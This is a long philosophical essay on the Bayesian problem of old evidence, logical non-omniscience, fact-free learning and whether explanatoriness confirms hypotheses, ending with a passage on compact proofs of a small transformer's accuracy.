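P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

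Let H be general relativity and E the surplus drift of Mercury's perihelion. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) = 1. They were also certain of E on the supposition that H was true, so P(E | H) = 1. P(H | E) therefore equals P(H), and E does not raise the probability of H. A little doubt about the observations barely changes this result. If P(E) is 0.99, E can raise a credence of 0.20 in H to at most 0.202.

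Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, follows Eells in separating two problems. The static problem is to explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity even though physicists have long known about both. The dynamic problem is to explain why confidence in the theory rose when Einstein found the connection between it and the orbit.

In the 1980s, Colin Howson proposed handling the static problem by asking how much E would raise scientists' confidence in H if they did not yet know E. This matches how people usually talk about evidence, but it is hard to say how confident the scientists would be in that case. Removing E from what someone knows leaves everything they learned because of E, such as the results of later experiments to check it. Sprenger adds that belief in E may have grown gradually, with no moment just before the scientist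 learned it, and that people might never have thought of H without E. David Christensen instead measures support by the difference between P(H | E) and P(H | not E). This difference can be large when P(E) is 0.99, but P(H | not E) may have no clear value when P(E) is exactly 1.

Howson's proposal does little to solve the dynamic problem. A logically omniscient person who had never heard of Mercury's drift would still know that general relativity implies it, and so would learn nothing from Einstein's derivation.

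### Treating the entailment as something one can learn

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that confidence in H rose in 1915 because of the discovery that H entails E, since E itself was already known. He let the sentence "H entails E" have its own credence, and treated it as a single unit whose truth the laws of probability do not settle. He required only that someone who is certain of H and of "H entails E" also be certain of E. He proved that a person can consistently be unsure of every non-trivial sentence of this form, and that infinitely many sets of credences with P(E) = 1 have P(H | H entails E) greater than P(H).

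Suppose, for example, that a scientist knows E and has a credence of 0.20 in H. Let X be the claim that H explains E, which she has not yet worked out. She thinks X has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Together, these numbers determine her credence in each of the four combinations of H and X being true or false.

| | H explains E (X) | H does not explain E (not X) | Total |
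|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| H is false | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

If she learns X, she discards the right-hand column, and her credence in H becomes 0.12 / 0.28, or about 0.43. If she learns that H does not explain E, her credence in H becomes 0.08 / 0.72, or about 0.11. So working out the consequences of H can more than double or nearly halve her confidence in it without any new observation.

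Before she starts, she gives the rise a probability of 0.28 and the fall 0.72. Her expected credence afterwards is 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11, which equals her current 0.20 apart from rounding. The expected credence always equals the current one, because P(X) × P(H | X) is P(H and X), P(not X) × P(H | not X) is P(H and not X), and the two add up to P(H). So nobody can expect an explanation they haven't heard yet to raise their confidence on average. A person who is sure that tomorrow's lecture will raise her credence to 0.43 should already have a credence of 0.43.

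The same arithmetic covers listeners who hear only successful explanations. If an explainer would certainly speak up whenever X is true, a listener who hears nothing should lower her credence in H from 0.20 to 0.11. Suppose instead that a persuasive explainer can make X look true in half of the cases where it is false. The chance that X looks true is then 0.8 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false, and a listener who knows this should raise her credence only to 0.25. Her evidence is that X looks true to her, so she has to judge how often that would happen if H were false.

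### When learning that H explains E should raise confidence

The rise to 0.43 depends on the assumption that X is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Garber's proof gives no reason to assume this. It shows that suitable credences exist, but not that Einstein's contemporaries had them or should have had them. Garber's successors looked for general conditions under which X raises the probability of H.

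Richard Jeffrey, also in 1983, assumed that learning that H entails either E or not-E does not make H less probable. His example was Newton, who knew that his theory of gravity would bear on the tides before he knew what it implied about them, and took this as a point in its favour. Sprenger thinks that Jeffrey confused whether a theory is worth working on with whether it is likely to be true. A theory that makes precise predictions on an interesting subject is worth working on, but it also has more ways of being wrong, so its precision is no reason to think it true.

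John Earman pointed out that Jeffrey's condition also has a strange consequence. Suppose someone is certain of E and thinks H equally likely to entail E and to entail its opposite. If H entails the opposite, H must be false. Jeffrey's condition requires that learning that H entails one or the other not lower her credence in H, so learning that H entails E must at least double it. The condition therefore cannot hold in this situation for a theory she already thinks more likely than not.

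Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) brought in a rival theory. Let X be the claim that H adequately explains E, and Y the claim that the rival does. Their conditions concern someone who already knows E:

1. H is more probable if only H explains E than if neither theory does.
2. H is more probable if only H explains E than if only the rival does.
3. H is more probable if both explain E than if only the rival does.
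4. H is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

They derive P(H | X) > P(H) from these conditions, leaving aside extreme cases. Suppose H has a probability of 0.5 if only H explains E, 0.3 if both theories do, 0.2 if neither does and 0.05 if only the rival does. Learning X, that H explains E, puts the probability of H between 0.3 and 0.5, and learning that X is false puts it between 0.05 and 0.2. The probability of H beforehand is a weighted average of these two results, so learning X must raise it, however likely the rival is to explain E.

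The conditions are easy to understand, and they cover explanations that fall short of strict entailment. But each condition already compares the probability of H with and without a successful explanation, so anyone who thinks, with Roche and Sober, that explaining E is no reason to believe H will reject them. In *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Kinney (2019) grants Garber's solution for the sake of argument, but contends that the extensions to weaker kinds of explanation, both this one and Sprenger's, are "either unsound or under-motivated".

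Sprenger combines Garber's idea with Howson's. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories but reasons imperfectly and does not know the full record of observations. Let R be the claim that H entails E. His conditions on this scientist's credences are:

1. P(E | H and R) = 1.
2. P(E | not H and R) = P(E | not H and not R), and both are above 0.
3. P(E | H and not R) is lower than the odds of R given H divided by the odds of R given not H.

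The first condition says that what a true theory entails is certain. The second says that what a false hypothesis would have implied is irrelevant. Sprenger imagines a man who has had to cancel a ski trip and remarks that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. The remark should not change anyone's opinion about whether he will buy one. The third condition requires that E should not be too likely when H is true but does not entail it. If R is equally likely whether or not H is true, the ratio is 1, and any probability of E below 1 in that case meets the requirement.

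Sprenger proves that under these conditions P(H | E and R) is greater than P(H | E). Suppose H has a probability of 0.20, E has a probability of 0.10 unless H is true and entails it, and R has a probability of 0.10 whether or not H is true. Learning E raises the probability of H to about 0.32, and then learning R raises it to about 0.71. If R had a probability of 0.50 instead, learning R would raise the probability of H only from 0.58 to 0.71. Sprenger notes that his account in this way gives more weight to surprising explanations, and gives none to a theory built to fit E, because its success was certain beforehand. This seems right for Mercury, since Einstein did not adjust general relativity to produce the 43 arcseconds.

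The main objection is that Sprenger's imaginary scientist does not know E, whereas Einstein did. Garber remarked in 1983 that imaginary credences cannot solve the dynamic problem, and critics have made the same point against Sprenger since 2020. Making the imaginary scientist nearly certain of E beforehand doesn't help much, because P(E | H and not R) will then normally be close to 1. The third condition then requires R to be more likely if H is true than if it is false, which is nearly the same as assuming that R confirms H.

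Sprenger's partial reply is to suppose that a real scientist's credences are the ones the imaginary scientist would have after learning E. In the example, the real scientist already knows E, and her credence rises from 0.32 to 0.71 when she learns R. This is the kind of change Garber wanted to explain. The reply works for anyone who had opinions about general relativity before hearing about Mercury. Einstein knew about Mercury first, so his starting credences are still a reconstruction.

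Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that Garber's solution and its successors have serious internal difficulties, that no solution of this type can work, and that a straightforward classical solution was already available. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, propose instead that people believe a hypothesis more strongly when they become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they know. On that view, someone could raise her credence in general relativity by discovering that a rival fails, without learning anything new about what general relativity implies.

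Glymour drew a more radical conclusion from his own example. He thought E bears on H because of a structural connection between them, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product. Sprenger answers that this objection applies to the whole Bayesian account of confirmation, which has done well on other puzzles. Glymour may be right about what makes E relevant to H, but a person deciding how much to rely on H still needs some degree of confidence in it, and discovering the connection should be able to affect that confidence.

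### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out yet

Garber added particular logical claims to the things a person can be unsure of. Others have tried to change the rules for credences. The statistician I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that ordinary probability theory requires omniscience, and later used "dynamic probability" to mean a probability that changes through thinking alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of her chances of winning can change as she calculates, although the pieces have not moved.

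Ian Hacking's version, from 1967, starts from the Dutch book argument. Ann loses money "in every possible case" only if the possible cases are the logically possible ones. Hacking proposed counting the cases that are possible for her personally, meaning those she has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. If she has not proved T, then in some of these cases T is false and her ticket pays nothing. Her credence of 0.9 therefore doesn't commit her to a loss in every case she has to consider.

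Pettigrew develops this into a general rule and illustrates it with three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the person considering them has not noticed this. For her, there are eight possible combinations of true and false, and any credences are permitted. She may give A 0.3, B 0.4 and C only 0.2. When she sees that C means "A or B", she can rule out four combinations, and her credence in C must now be from 0.4 to 0.7. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, she can rule out another combination, and her credence in C must be exactly 0.7. Each ordinary law of probability constrains her credences once she discovers the logical facts behind it.

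On this account, an explanation can work without teaching the listener any sentence she had an opinion about. When she notices what C means, she rules out some combinations. But Pettigrew also shows why Garber needed to add the sentence "H entails E". Suppose Einstein has credences only in H and E. Learning that H entails E rules out the case in which H is true and E is false, but he was already certain of E, so that case had a credence of 0 and ruling it out changes nothing. If he also has a credence in "H entails E", four cases remain in which E is true, as in the table above, and his credence in H can rise.

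Sinan Dogramaci objects that requiring people to be certain of whatever holds in all their personal possibilities is empty, because any claim might be false as far as someone can tell. Pettigrew replies that although no claim has to be certain for everyone, each person must be certain of some claims. For example, he has proved one law of propositional logic many times while teaching, so he would be irrational to doubt it, though a beginner might not be.

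The account is very permissive, because it allows someone who never examines the form of C to keep a credence of 0.2 in it indefinitely. Pettigrew appeals here to Good's theorem that free information never makes the expected result of a decision worse. Someone who has something at stake and could settle a question with a moment's thought is open to criticism for not doing so, though someone who would need ten years may not be.

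A harder problem is what someone should believe before an implication is proved. Garrabrant and colleagues object that Hacking's approach and others like it relax the laws of probability during this period but leave open what credence she should have. For example, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they were tempted to become more confident that there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2), and wanted to know whether they should and by how much.

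### Prices for unproved theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises it each day, while a slow procedure proves theorems one at a time. They treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Traders buy and sell these shares, and the algorithm must set prices so that no trader with a fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Any sequence of daily prices that meets this standard is called a logical inductor.

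This weakens the Dutch book argument to suit reasoners with limited time. Being exploited by a bookmaker who knows a very hard theorem no longer counts against a reasoner, but being exploited by one who uses a quick and systematic method still does. To construct such prices, Garrabrant and colleagues use the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it would not trade. They combine more traders into one large trader as the days pass, and set prices at which that combined trader would not trade.

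Each day the market sets a price for the claim that the remainder program prints 0 on some new, very large input. If these prices stay low, a trader can keep buying shares and collect a dollar on each one when the slow procedure confirms the claim. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends this argument to any pattern that a fast method can identify. If prices fail to reflect the pattern, a trader can use it to make money. The prices for the remainder program must therefore rise towards a dollar, often long before anyone could have run the program on those inputs. Where no fast method finds a pattern, prices settle at the overall frequency of true claims. If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

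A logical inductor also follows the rule from the example with 0.20. In the long run, its current probability for a claim matches its forecast of the probability it will assign later, so it does not predict that further computation will raise or lower that probability on average. It does predict that its later probabilities will be more accurate.

Much of this learning is induction, even though it is about mathematics. A logical inductor can become confident that the next output is 0 because similar claims have turned out true, without having found the reason. This is closer to the sampler's method than to mechanistic estimation. Learning from instances also has limits. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner who checks more and more instances of a true generalisation should approach certainty that it always holds. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do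 this for every true generalisation and also have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit. A logical inductor does not meet Gaifman's requirement.

The account's guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unspecified and possibly enormous time, so they don't determine how much Einstein, or a reader of Zhang's proof, should have revised a probability on a given day. The algorithm also wastes computing resources and has no method for choosing what to reason about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and describe its bearing on old evidence as interesting but unclear. They do show that someone can have probabilities for unproved claims, and systematic standards for revising them, without being omniscient.

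### Patterns in data that one already has

People who learn without new facts usually do so by noticing, or being shown, a regularity in what they already knew, rather than by proving a theorem. For example, a friend might ask someone who knows a good deal about the wars of the last two centuries to name one between two established democracies. She is surprised that she can think of very few, and changes her mind about where the next war is likely to start.

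The economists Enriqueta Aragones, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler call this fact-free learning, and think it happens partly because such regularities are hard to compute. In *Fact-Free Learning* (2005) they study linear regression, which predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others. R² measures how well the prediction fits the data, from 0 for no better than always guessing the average to 1 for a perfect fit. With enough variables almost any data will fit well, so a good explanation uses few. They ask how hard it is to find a small set of variables in a given dataset that reaches a chosen R².

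"Fact-Free Learning" proves that finding a small set of variables that fits the data well in a regression is computationally hard in the technical sense. A method that always solved this problem quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other problems quickly, and computer scientists have looked for fast methods for those problems for decades without finding any. Trying every set soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. There are about 2 million ways to choose 5 variables from 50, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. A computer that ran a million regressions a second would need about 200 days to try all 17 trillion. For 20 variables out of 200, it would need about 50 trillion years. Better methods can skip many of these sets, but no known method is fast on all data.

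Someone who is told which ten variables to use can easily check the suggestion by running a single regression and looking at the R². She had no practical way of finding those variables herself, even though she had all the data and their fit followed from it. Being shown the pattern is therefore very valuable, and her failure to see it earlier doesn't suggest carelessness. By Turri's standard, which asks whether a person has some means of reaching a justified belief, she probably had no justification for believing in the pattern until someone pointed it out.

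The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and many real datasets have patterns that simple methods find at once. It also concerns only the fit to the data at hand. Once the listener has run the regression, she can be practically certain that the ten variables fit the cases she knows about. Whether they will fit new cases is an inductive question, and the large search that made the pattern valuable is also a reason to doubt that it will hold. Suppose that twenty elections each went one of two ways, and that an explainer searched a million yes-or-no facts about the candidates for one that matched every result. If the facts were as random as coin tosses, each would have about one chance in a million of matching, so he could expect to find about one. The listener can confirm all twenty matches herself, but to judge the next election she also needs to know how many facts he tried, and she has to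 take his word for that.

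## Whether explaining the data is itself a reason to believe

A claim can imply a fact without explaining it. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the position of the sun together imply the flagpole's height, but the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. When Einstein derived Mercury's surplus drift, physicists learned that his theory both implies and explains the drift. Philosophers disagree about whether the explanation gave physicists any more reason to believe the theory than the implication alone did.

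### Inference to the best explanation

In inference to the best explanation, we conclude that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, give an everyday example. Someone remembers putting a pizza in the refrigerator, finds it gone in the morning, and concludes that her roommate ate it, since she knows that her roommate tends to eat pizza in the morning. Gilbert Harman named the method in 1965. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, quotes his suggestions for ranking explanations by which is simpler, is more plausible, explains more, and is less ad hoc. Harman also held that all reasoning beyond deduction is of this kind. William Lycan calls this view "ferocious explanationism", and few philosophers share it. Lange makes the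 much weaker claim that explanatory quality sometimes counts in a hypothesis's favor.

Bas van Fraassen made a well-known objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989. As Roche and Sober describe it, he took the method to be a two-step rule. An observation first raises the probability of a hypothesis in the ordinary Bayesian way, and the hypothesis then gets a bonus if it would explain the observation well. Van Fraassen argued that a bookmaker could make a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against anyone who follows this rule.

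Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, borrow Wesley Salmon's example of a machine that makes some fair pennies and some crooked ones that land heads 95% of the time. Suppose that half the pennies are crooked, and that someone picks one at random, tosses it and gets heads. Bayes' theorem raises her credence that it is crooked from 0.50 to about 0.66. She thinks a crooked penny would explain the result better than a fair one, so she raises her credence further, to 0.75.

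A bookmaker who knows her habit can exploit it. Before the toss, he buys a ticket from her that pays a dollar if the penny is crooked. He pays 66 cents, which she considers a fair price, and they agree to cancel the sale if the penny lands tails. If it lands heads, she now values the ticket at 75 cents and buys it back at that price, so she loses about 9 cents whether or not the penny is crooked. If it lands tails, she loses nothing on the ticket, but the bookmaker can add a small bet on tails, at odds she also considers fair, so that she loses about 7 cents whether the penny lands heads or tails.

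Some defenders of the method, such as Igor Douven, accept a bonus rule and dispute the objection. Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, agrees with van Fraassen that bonus rules are incoherent but considers them an uncharitable version of the method. A more common defence is that the probabilities in Bayes' theorem already reflect explanatory quality. McCain and Poston imagine two rival explanations of two facts, with starting credences of 0.3 and 0.7. The first gives each fact a probability of 0.9, and the second 0.3. If the facts are otherwise independent, learning both raises the credence in the first explanation from 0.3 to about 0.79 without a bonus. A critic can answer that this calculation used only the probabilities and would give the same result if neither hypothesis explained anything.

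### The screening-off thesis

Someone who awards a bonus changes her credence without learning anything. But she might also learn, as a further fact, that a hypothesis would explain what she has observed, and she can update on that fact without incoherence. Roche and Sober ask whether it should make any difference to her. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. (In the discussion of Mercury, E stood for the evidence.) Their argument runs as follows:

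1. Comparing P(H | E) with P(H) does not show whether explaining supports H, because someone with no idea whether O is true should not count E in H's favour.
2. Comparing P(H | O and E) with P(H) does not show it either, because O may support H by itself.
3. E therefore adds support only if P(H | O and E) is greater than P(H | O).
4. In a representative case, the two are equal.
5. So O screens off E from H, and someone who knows O gets no further reason to believe H from the fact that H would explain it.

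In a representative case from *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, Roche and Sober suppose a researcher examines a large random sample of people over 50. She finds that 30% of them were heavy smokers before that age, but 70% of those who later got lung cancer were. Joe is over 50 and was not in the sample. Her credence that he was a heavy smoker should start at about 0.3 and rise to about 0.7 when she learns that he got lung cancer. She then learns that if Joe did smoke heavily, his smoking would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think she should stay at 0.7, because this does not change her estimate of the share of lung cancer patients who were heavy smokers.

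E would be new information for her. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and cause lung cancer. On that hypothesis, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, yet the 70% would be the same. But if people stopped smoking, lung cancer would become rarer only if smoking causes it. So anyone deciding whether to quit needs to know which explanation is right, though someone guessing at Joe's past does not.

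A well-established theory can play the same role as the frequencies. Suppose Jack is either Jill's brother or her father, and he has one copy of a rare gene. According to genetics, the probability that Jill has it too is 0.5 in either case. Someone who then learns that Jack's having the gene would explain Jill's having it can infer that Jack is her father, but the probability that Jill has the gene stays at 0.5.

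Roche and Sober also argue against the fallback of giving explanatory hypotheses higher credences before any evidence comes in. How much a hypothesis explains depends on what else is true. The hypothesis that a man smoked heavily explains a lot if he gets lung cancer and much less if he does not. Before anyone has observed anything, we can't tell whether the hypothesis deserves a high credence because it explains a lot or a low one because it explains little.

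One case probably cannot represent all the others. Climenhaga imagines an oracle who reveals that if O and E are both true, so is H. Someone who knows O and trusts the oracle will become certain of H on learning E. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, accept that such cases exist and regret writing that explanatoriness "cannot" provide a boost. They now claim only that O screens off E in many realistic cases where people have frequency data.

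They think this is still enough to refute some standard versions of inference to the best explanation, and they give a medical example with invented figures. A patient has a facial rash and pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs. Of people with both symptoms, 9% have lupus, which causes both. Another 9% have both flu, which causes the pleuritis, and Bloom's disease, which causes the rash. Lupus is the more unified explanation because one illness accounts for both symptoms. Suppose it is also at least as good in every other way and there are no other candidates. A doctor who knows the frequencies should still give lupus a credence of 0.09, the same as the rival explanation, and should not believe the patient has it.

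### Whether the frequencies depend on explanation

Climenhaga objects that the researcher could not use her frequencies without assuming some explanatory connection, meaning that smoking causes cancer, cancer causes smoking, or something else causes both. If she knew that there was no connection, she would have to regard the surplus of smokers among the cancer patients as a fluke. She should not expect a fluke to continue, so learning that Joe has cancer should leave her credence that he smoked at 0.3. Learning that there is a connection should therefore raise her credence. For example, if she is 90% sure of a connection, her credence should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66, and learning that there is one should raise it to 0.70.

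Roche and Sober reply that a large random sample is enough to estimate the frequency in the population, without any view about causes. They also deny that correlations between causally unconnected things are always flukes. In an example of Sober's, British bread prices and the sea level in Venice both rise steadily for two centuries for separate reasons, so days with high prices are reliably days with high water. They also find a mistake in Climenhaga's argument against their original thesis. At one point he assumes that only smoking could give the patient cancer. On that assumption, the cancer alone makes it certain that the patient smoked, so E cannot add anything.

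How much the explanation adds seems to depend mostly on the size of the sample. With twenty thousand patients, a chance surplus this large is so unlikely that the researcher can ignore it. But chance is a serious possibility if she has seen only twenty, and learning that smoke damages the lungs should then make her more willing to rely on what she has seen. Climenhaga accepts that the explanation makes less difference as the data accumulate.

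Lange agrees that E makes no difference in Joe's case, but he thinks that beliefs about explanation have already influenced which frequencies the researcher uses. Suppose she finds out that Joe is an extraterrestrial from a distant galaxy. She will stop using human frequencies to judge whether he smoked, because she no longer thinks the causes of smoking in her sample are the ones that might act on him. Roche and Sober can say that Joe is not a random member of the population she sampled. But she needs some reason to treat him as a member of one population rather than another, and Lange's answer, that she looks for similar causes, is a good one.

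A ferocious explanationist can go further and treat the step from the sample to the population as an inference to the best explanation. *A Ferocious Response to the Screening-off Thesis* (2022) argues that Roche and Sober do not challenge this view even in principle.

### Cases without frequencies

In 2017 Lange offered a robbery as a realistic case in which E does raise the probability of H, and in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not* (2020) he defends it against Roche and Sober's criticism. A simplified version shows where Lange disagrees with Roche and Sober. The police find one blond hair in an emptied safe. They think the thief is equally likely to be Jones, who is blond, or Smith, who has brown hair. There is an even chance that the hair came from the thief, and if it did not, an even chance that it would be blond. The blond hair raises their credence in Jones's guilt from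 0.50 to 0.75. They then learn E, that if Jones was the thief, his guilt would explain the blond hair.

Roche and Sober find it strange that this should count against Jones. E excludes the possibility that Jones did it and the hair came from someone else, which is one way he could be guilty. If the police remove only that possibility, their credence in his guilt falls to 0.67. Lange replies that a real discovery of this kind would suggest that the hair came from the thief, whoever the thief was. That would count against Smith, and if it were conclusive, Jones would certainly be guilty. Either result is possible, depending on what else the police believe. Even if Lange is right, the police have gained new evidence about where the hair came from, so the case does not show that an explanation can help someone who learns no new fact.

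Lange's other example comes from early twentieth-century physics. Physicists knew that the glow of hot bodies behaved as if light came in separate packets, or quanta. Einstein and a few others thought that light might really come in quanta. If it did, other phenomena should show the same pattern, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Most physicists thought that any such agreement would be a coincidence, so finding the pattern in hot bodies gave them no reason to expect it elsewhere. Lange compares this with tossing a coin three times. If the coin is known to be fair, a first head raises the probability of three heads from 1/8 to 1/4, but only because one of the three has already landed heads. The other two tosses are no more likely to land heads than before. If the coin might have heads on both sides, a first head also makes heads more likely on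 the other tosses.

Roche and Sober answer that a common cause does not always make two things more likely to match. If students who plagiarise together take care to leave out a well-known passage, finding it in two students' essays suggests that they worked separately. Lange accepts this and thinks that Einstein's allies relied on long experience, in which unexpected similarities have more often turned out to have a common cause.

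By 2020, the two sides agreed that explaining O makes H more probable given some background beliefs but not others. Roche and Sober conclude that explanatoriness is like any other fact in this respect. They grant that if people in red vests gave the right answer more often than others, a red vest would be evidence that its wearer's answer was right. But that would not make red vests a suitable basis for a theory of inference, and inference to the best explanation is supposed to be such a theory.

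Lange thinks this sets the wrong standard, because no evidence of any kind works without background beliefs. In his view, no fixed list of virtues makes an explanation more credible. If similar phenomena have usually had messy explanations, we should expect a messy one again. He thinks explanation is special because the relevant background beliefs are themselves about explanations, and nobody can do without such beliefs. Someone who reports seeing a red apple is already claiming that the apple explains why she made the report. To judge how reliable such reports are, she also has to decide which of her past reports came about in a similar way. Lange admits that this argument rests on a contested theory of perception.

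One of Lange's historical cases is relevant to a reader who gets no new data. Benjamin Franklin's experiment suggested that a hollow charged conductor exerts no electrical force inside itself. Scientists already knew that a hollow shell exerts no gravitational force inside itself, and that this is because gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1767 Joseph Priestley inferred that electrical force follows the same law. A reader who knew both facts could become more confident of the law just from hearing the parallel, even though there was no sample of forces from which to calculate a frequency. Lange thinks that only the similarity between the two explanations connects the facts. A critic might say that the reader needs only to believe that laws with similar consequences tend to have similar forms, but it is hard to justify this belief without mentioning that the laws explain those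 consequences.

### Tom, Sally and the urn

McCain and Poston replied to Roche and Sober in 2014 by distinguishing how high a credence is from how resilient it is, meaning how little further data would change it. They imagine an urn of a thousand x-spheres, some blue and some red. Sally knows, but Tom does not, that the spheres would decay and cause an enormous explosion if there were unequal numbers of the two colours. Both watch someone draw ten spheres at random, five of them blue, and put them back.

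Suppose Tom began by thinking every proportion of blue equally likely. His credence that the next sphere will be blue is then very nearly the number of blue spheres so far plus 1, divided by the number of draws plus 2, which gives 6/12, or 0.50. Sally's credence is also 0.50, because the urn has not exploded and so must hold 500 spheres of each colour. The next ten draws are all blue. Tom's credence rises to 16/22, or about 0.73. Sally's stays at 0.50, and she regards the run as bad luck with a probability of about one in a thousand.

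Before the second ten draws, Sally and Tom had the same credence, so their credences alone would not have shown the difference between them. McCain and Poston conclude that an explanation can improve someone's evidence without changing her credence. But the improvement depends on how sure she is of the explanation. If Sally had started out only 80% sure that unequal urns explode, and had otherwise reasoned as Tom did, the second ten draws would have moved her credence to about 0.60. If she is certain but wrong, her credence will stay at 0.50 even as blue spheres keep coming out of an urn that is nearly all blue.

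In their 2014 reply, Roche and Sober accept that Sally's credence is more resilient but deny that her explanation makes it so. She knows what happens to unequal urns, and Tom does not. Once that is taken into account, they think, her ability to explain the draws adds nothing. They also point out that the case falls outside their thesis, which is about whether a hypothesis gains support from what it would explain. Sally already believes her explanation and uses it to support a prediction.

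In *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, McCain and Poston reply that Roche and Sober wrongly separate Sally's explanation from her knowledge of the causes. If explaining an event means giving its causes, the two are the same, so the explanation cannot add anything to the knowledge. They regard the screening-off test as a sensible rule against "counting the same facts twice", but one that does not show the facts were irrelevant when first counted.

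A small change to the story favours Roche and Sober. If someone Tom trusts completely has counted the spheres and tells him that there are 500 of each colour, Tom will stay at 0.50 after the ten blue draws, as Sally does, although he has no idea why the numbers are equal. Sally may not know why either. The threat of an explosion tells her that a surviving urn must be balanced, but not how it came to hold 500 of each colour. Her advantage over Tom is that she knows a general law, which lets her predict the contents of other urns too, while he knows only the count for this one. That is an advantage in information, and explanations often carry general information of this kind.

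In their later paper, McCain and Poston describe a case in which an explanation gives a belief a second support. Someone has overwhelming statistics showing that smoking causes cancer, and then learns how it does so. Her credence may hardly change, since it was already close to 1. But if part of the data later turned out to be fabricated, her knowledge of the mechanism would keep her credence high. Climenhaga would say that she has simply acquired more evidence, and that this changes other credences, such as how probable she thinks the causal claim is without the statistics. On both accounts her belief is better supported than before, provided that her reasons for accepting the mechanism do not come from the same data.

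### When a listener has not seen what follows

Sally's law and the smoking mechanism are facts about the world that a listener might not know. But someone who already has the code of the remainder program can work out from it, with some algebra, whether and why the output is always 0. Roche and Sober (2019) quote Lange's 2017 point that the screening-off test is trivial when E is logically necessary. For a logically omniscient reasoner, P(H | O and E) then equals P(H | O) whether or not explaining matters. Roche and Sober accept the equality but reply that E is not a necessary truth in cases like Joe's. The test therefore cannot show whether explaining matters for a listener who already has a complete description of the system.

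For agents who are not omniscient, Roche and Sober make a concession in their 2014 paper. Let I be the claim that H logically implies O. They allow that learning I may raise someone's confidence in H, as Garber proposed, and that hearing that H would explain O may do so too, especially if she takes this as a sign that H implies O. But they hold that E has nothing left to contribute once she knows the implication:

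P(H | O and I and E) = P(H | O and I).

They compare this with saying that a cube of ice cooled the lemonade. The ice was a cube, but it cooled the lemonade because it was ice.

McCain and Poston again reply that seeing how a result follows is sometimes the same as having an explanation of it. In pure mathematics especially, the explanation may consist of nothing more. If so, when Roche and Sober credit seeing how a result follows, they are crediting the explanation. But the two differ in the prime program, where the multiplication proves the failure at 40 without explaining the earlier successes. A listener who has followed the multiplication has no reason to wait for an explanation of those successes, as she would if it added support of its own.

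So Roche and Sober's account seems right for a listener who can follow every step. Her confidence should rise because she sees what follows from the information she already had, and a proof of the same conclusion would raise it as much even if it explained nothing. An explanation can still be useful to her, since it may be the easiest or only way for her to see what follows.

A listener who cannot follow the steps has to treat "this would explain it" as a sign that some implication exists. How good a sign it is depends on how often accounts that sound explanatory do involve such an implication. Roche and Sober would treat that as an ordinary question about reliability, like the question about red vests. Lange would add that the listener can ask whether accounts of this kind have turned out to be true of similar things. This helps when she has no record of how reliable such accounts are, but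 only if she is right about which things are similar.

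## Proving a network's accuracy from an account of how it works

Someone who cannot follow an explanation step by step may be able to have a program follow it instead. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with explanations of neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote programs that read a network's weights, rely on an account of how the network works, and return a number such as 95%. For each program, they also gave a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. If the program returns 95%, the argument and a record of the program's calculation together prove that the network is right on at least 95% of its inputs.

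A program that always returns 0% meets this standard but is useless. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on every possible input and return its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof is both exhaustive observation and a very long deduction from the weights, since each run only works out what the weights imply. It needs no account of how the network works. Gross and colleagues wanted to know how many of the runs such an account could replace, and how much weaker the guarantee would be.

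### A network that picks the largest number

The researchers chose a task small enough that they could test a network on every possible input. The network receives K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. With K = 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it has a single layer and only about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences. The networks' average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

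The network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score and outputs the one with the highest score. Its attention part assigns a weight to each number in the sequence. Its output part turns each number into scores for the 64 answers, and the network averages these scores using the attention weights. A direct path adds further scores that depend on the last number in the sequence.

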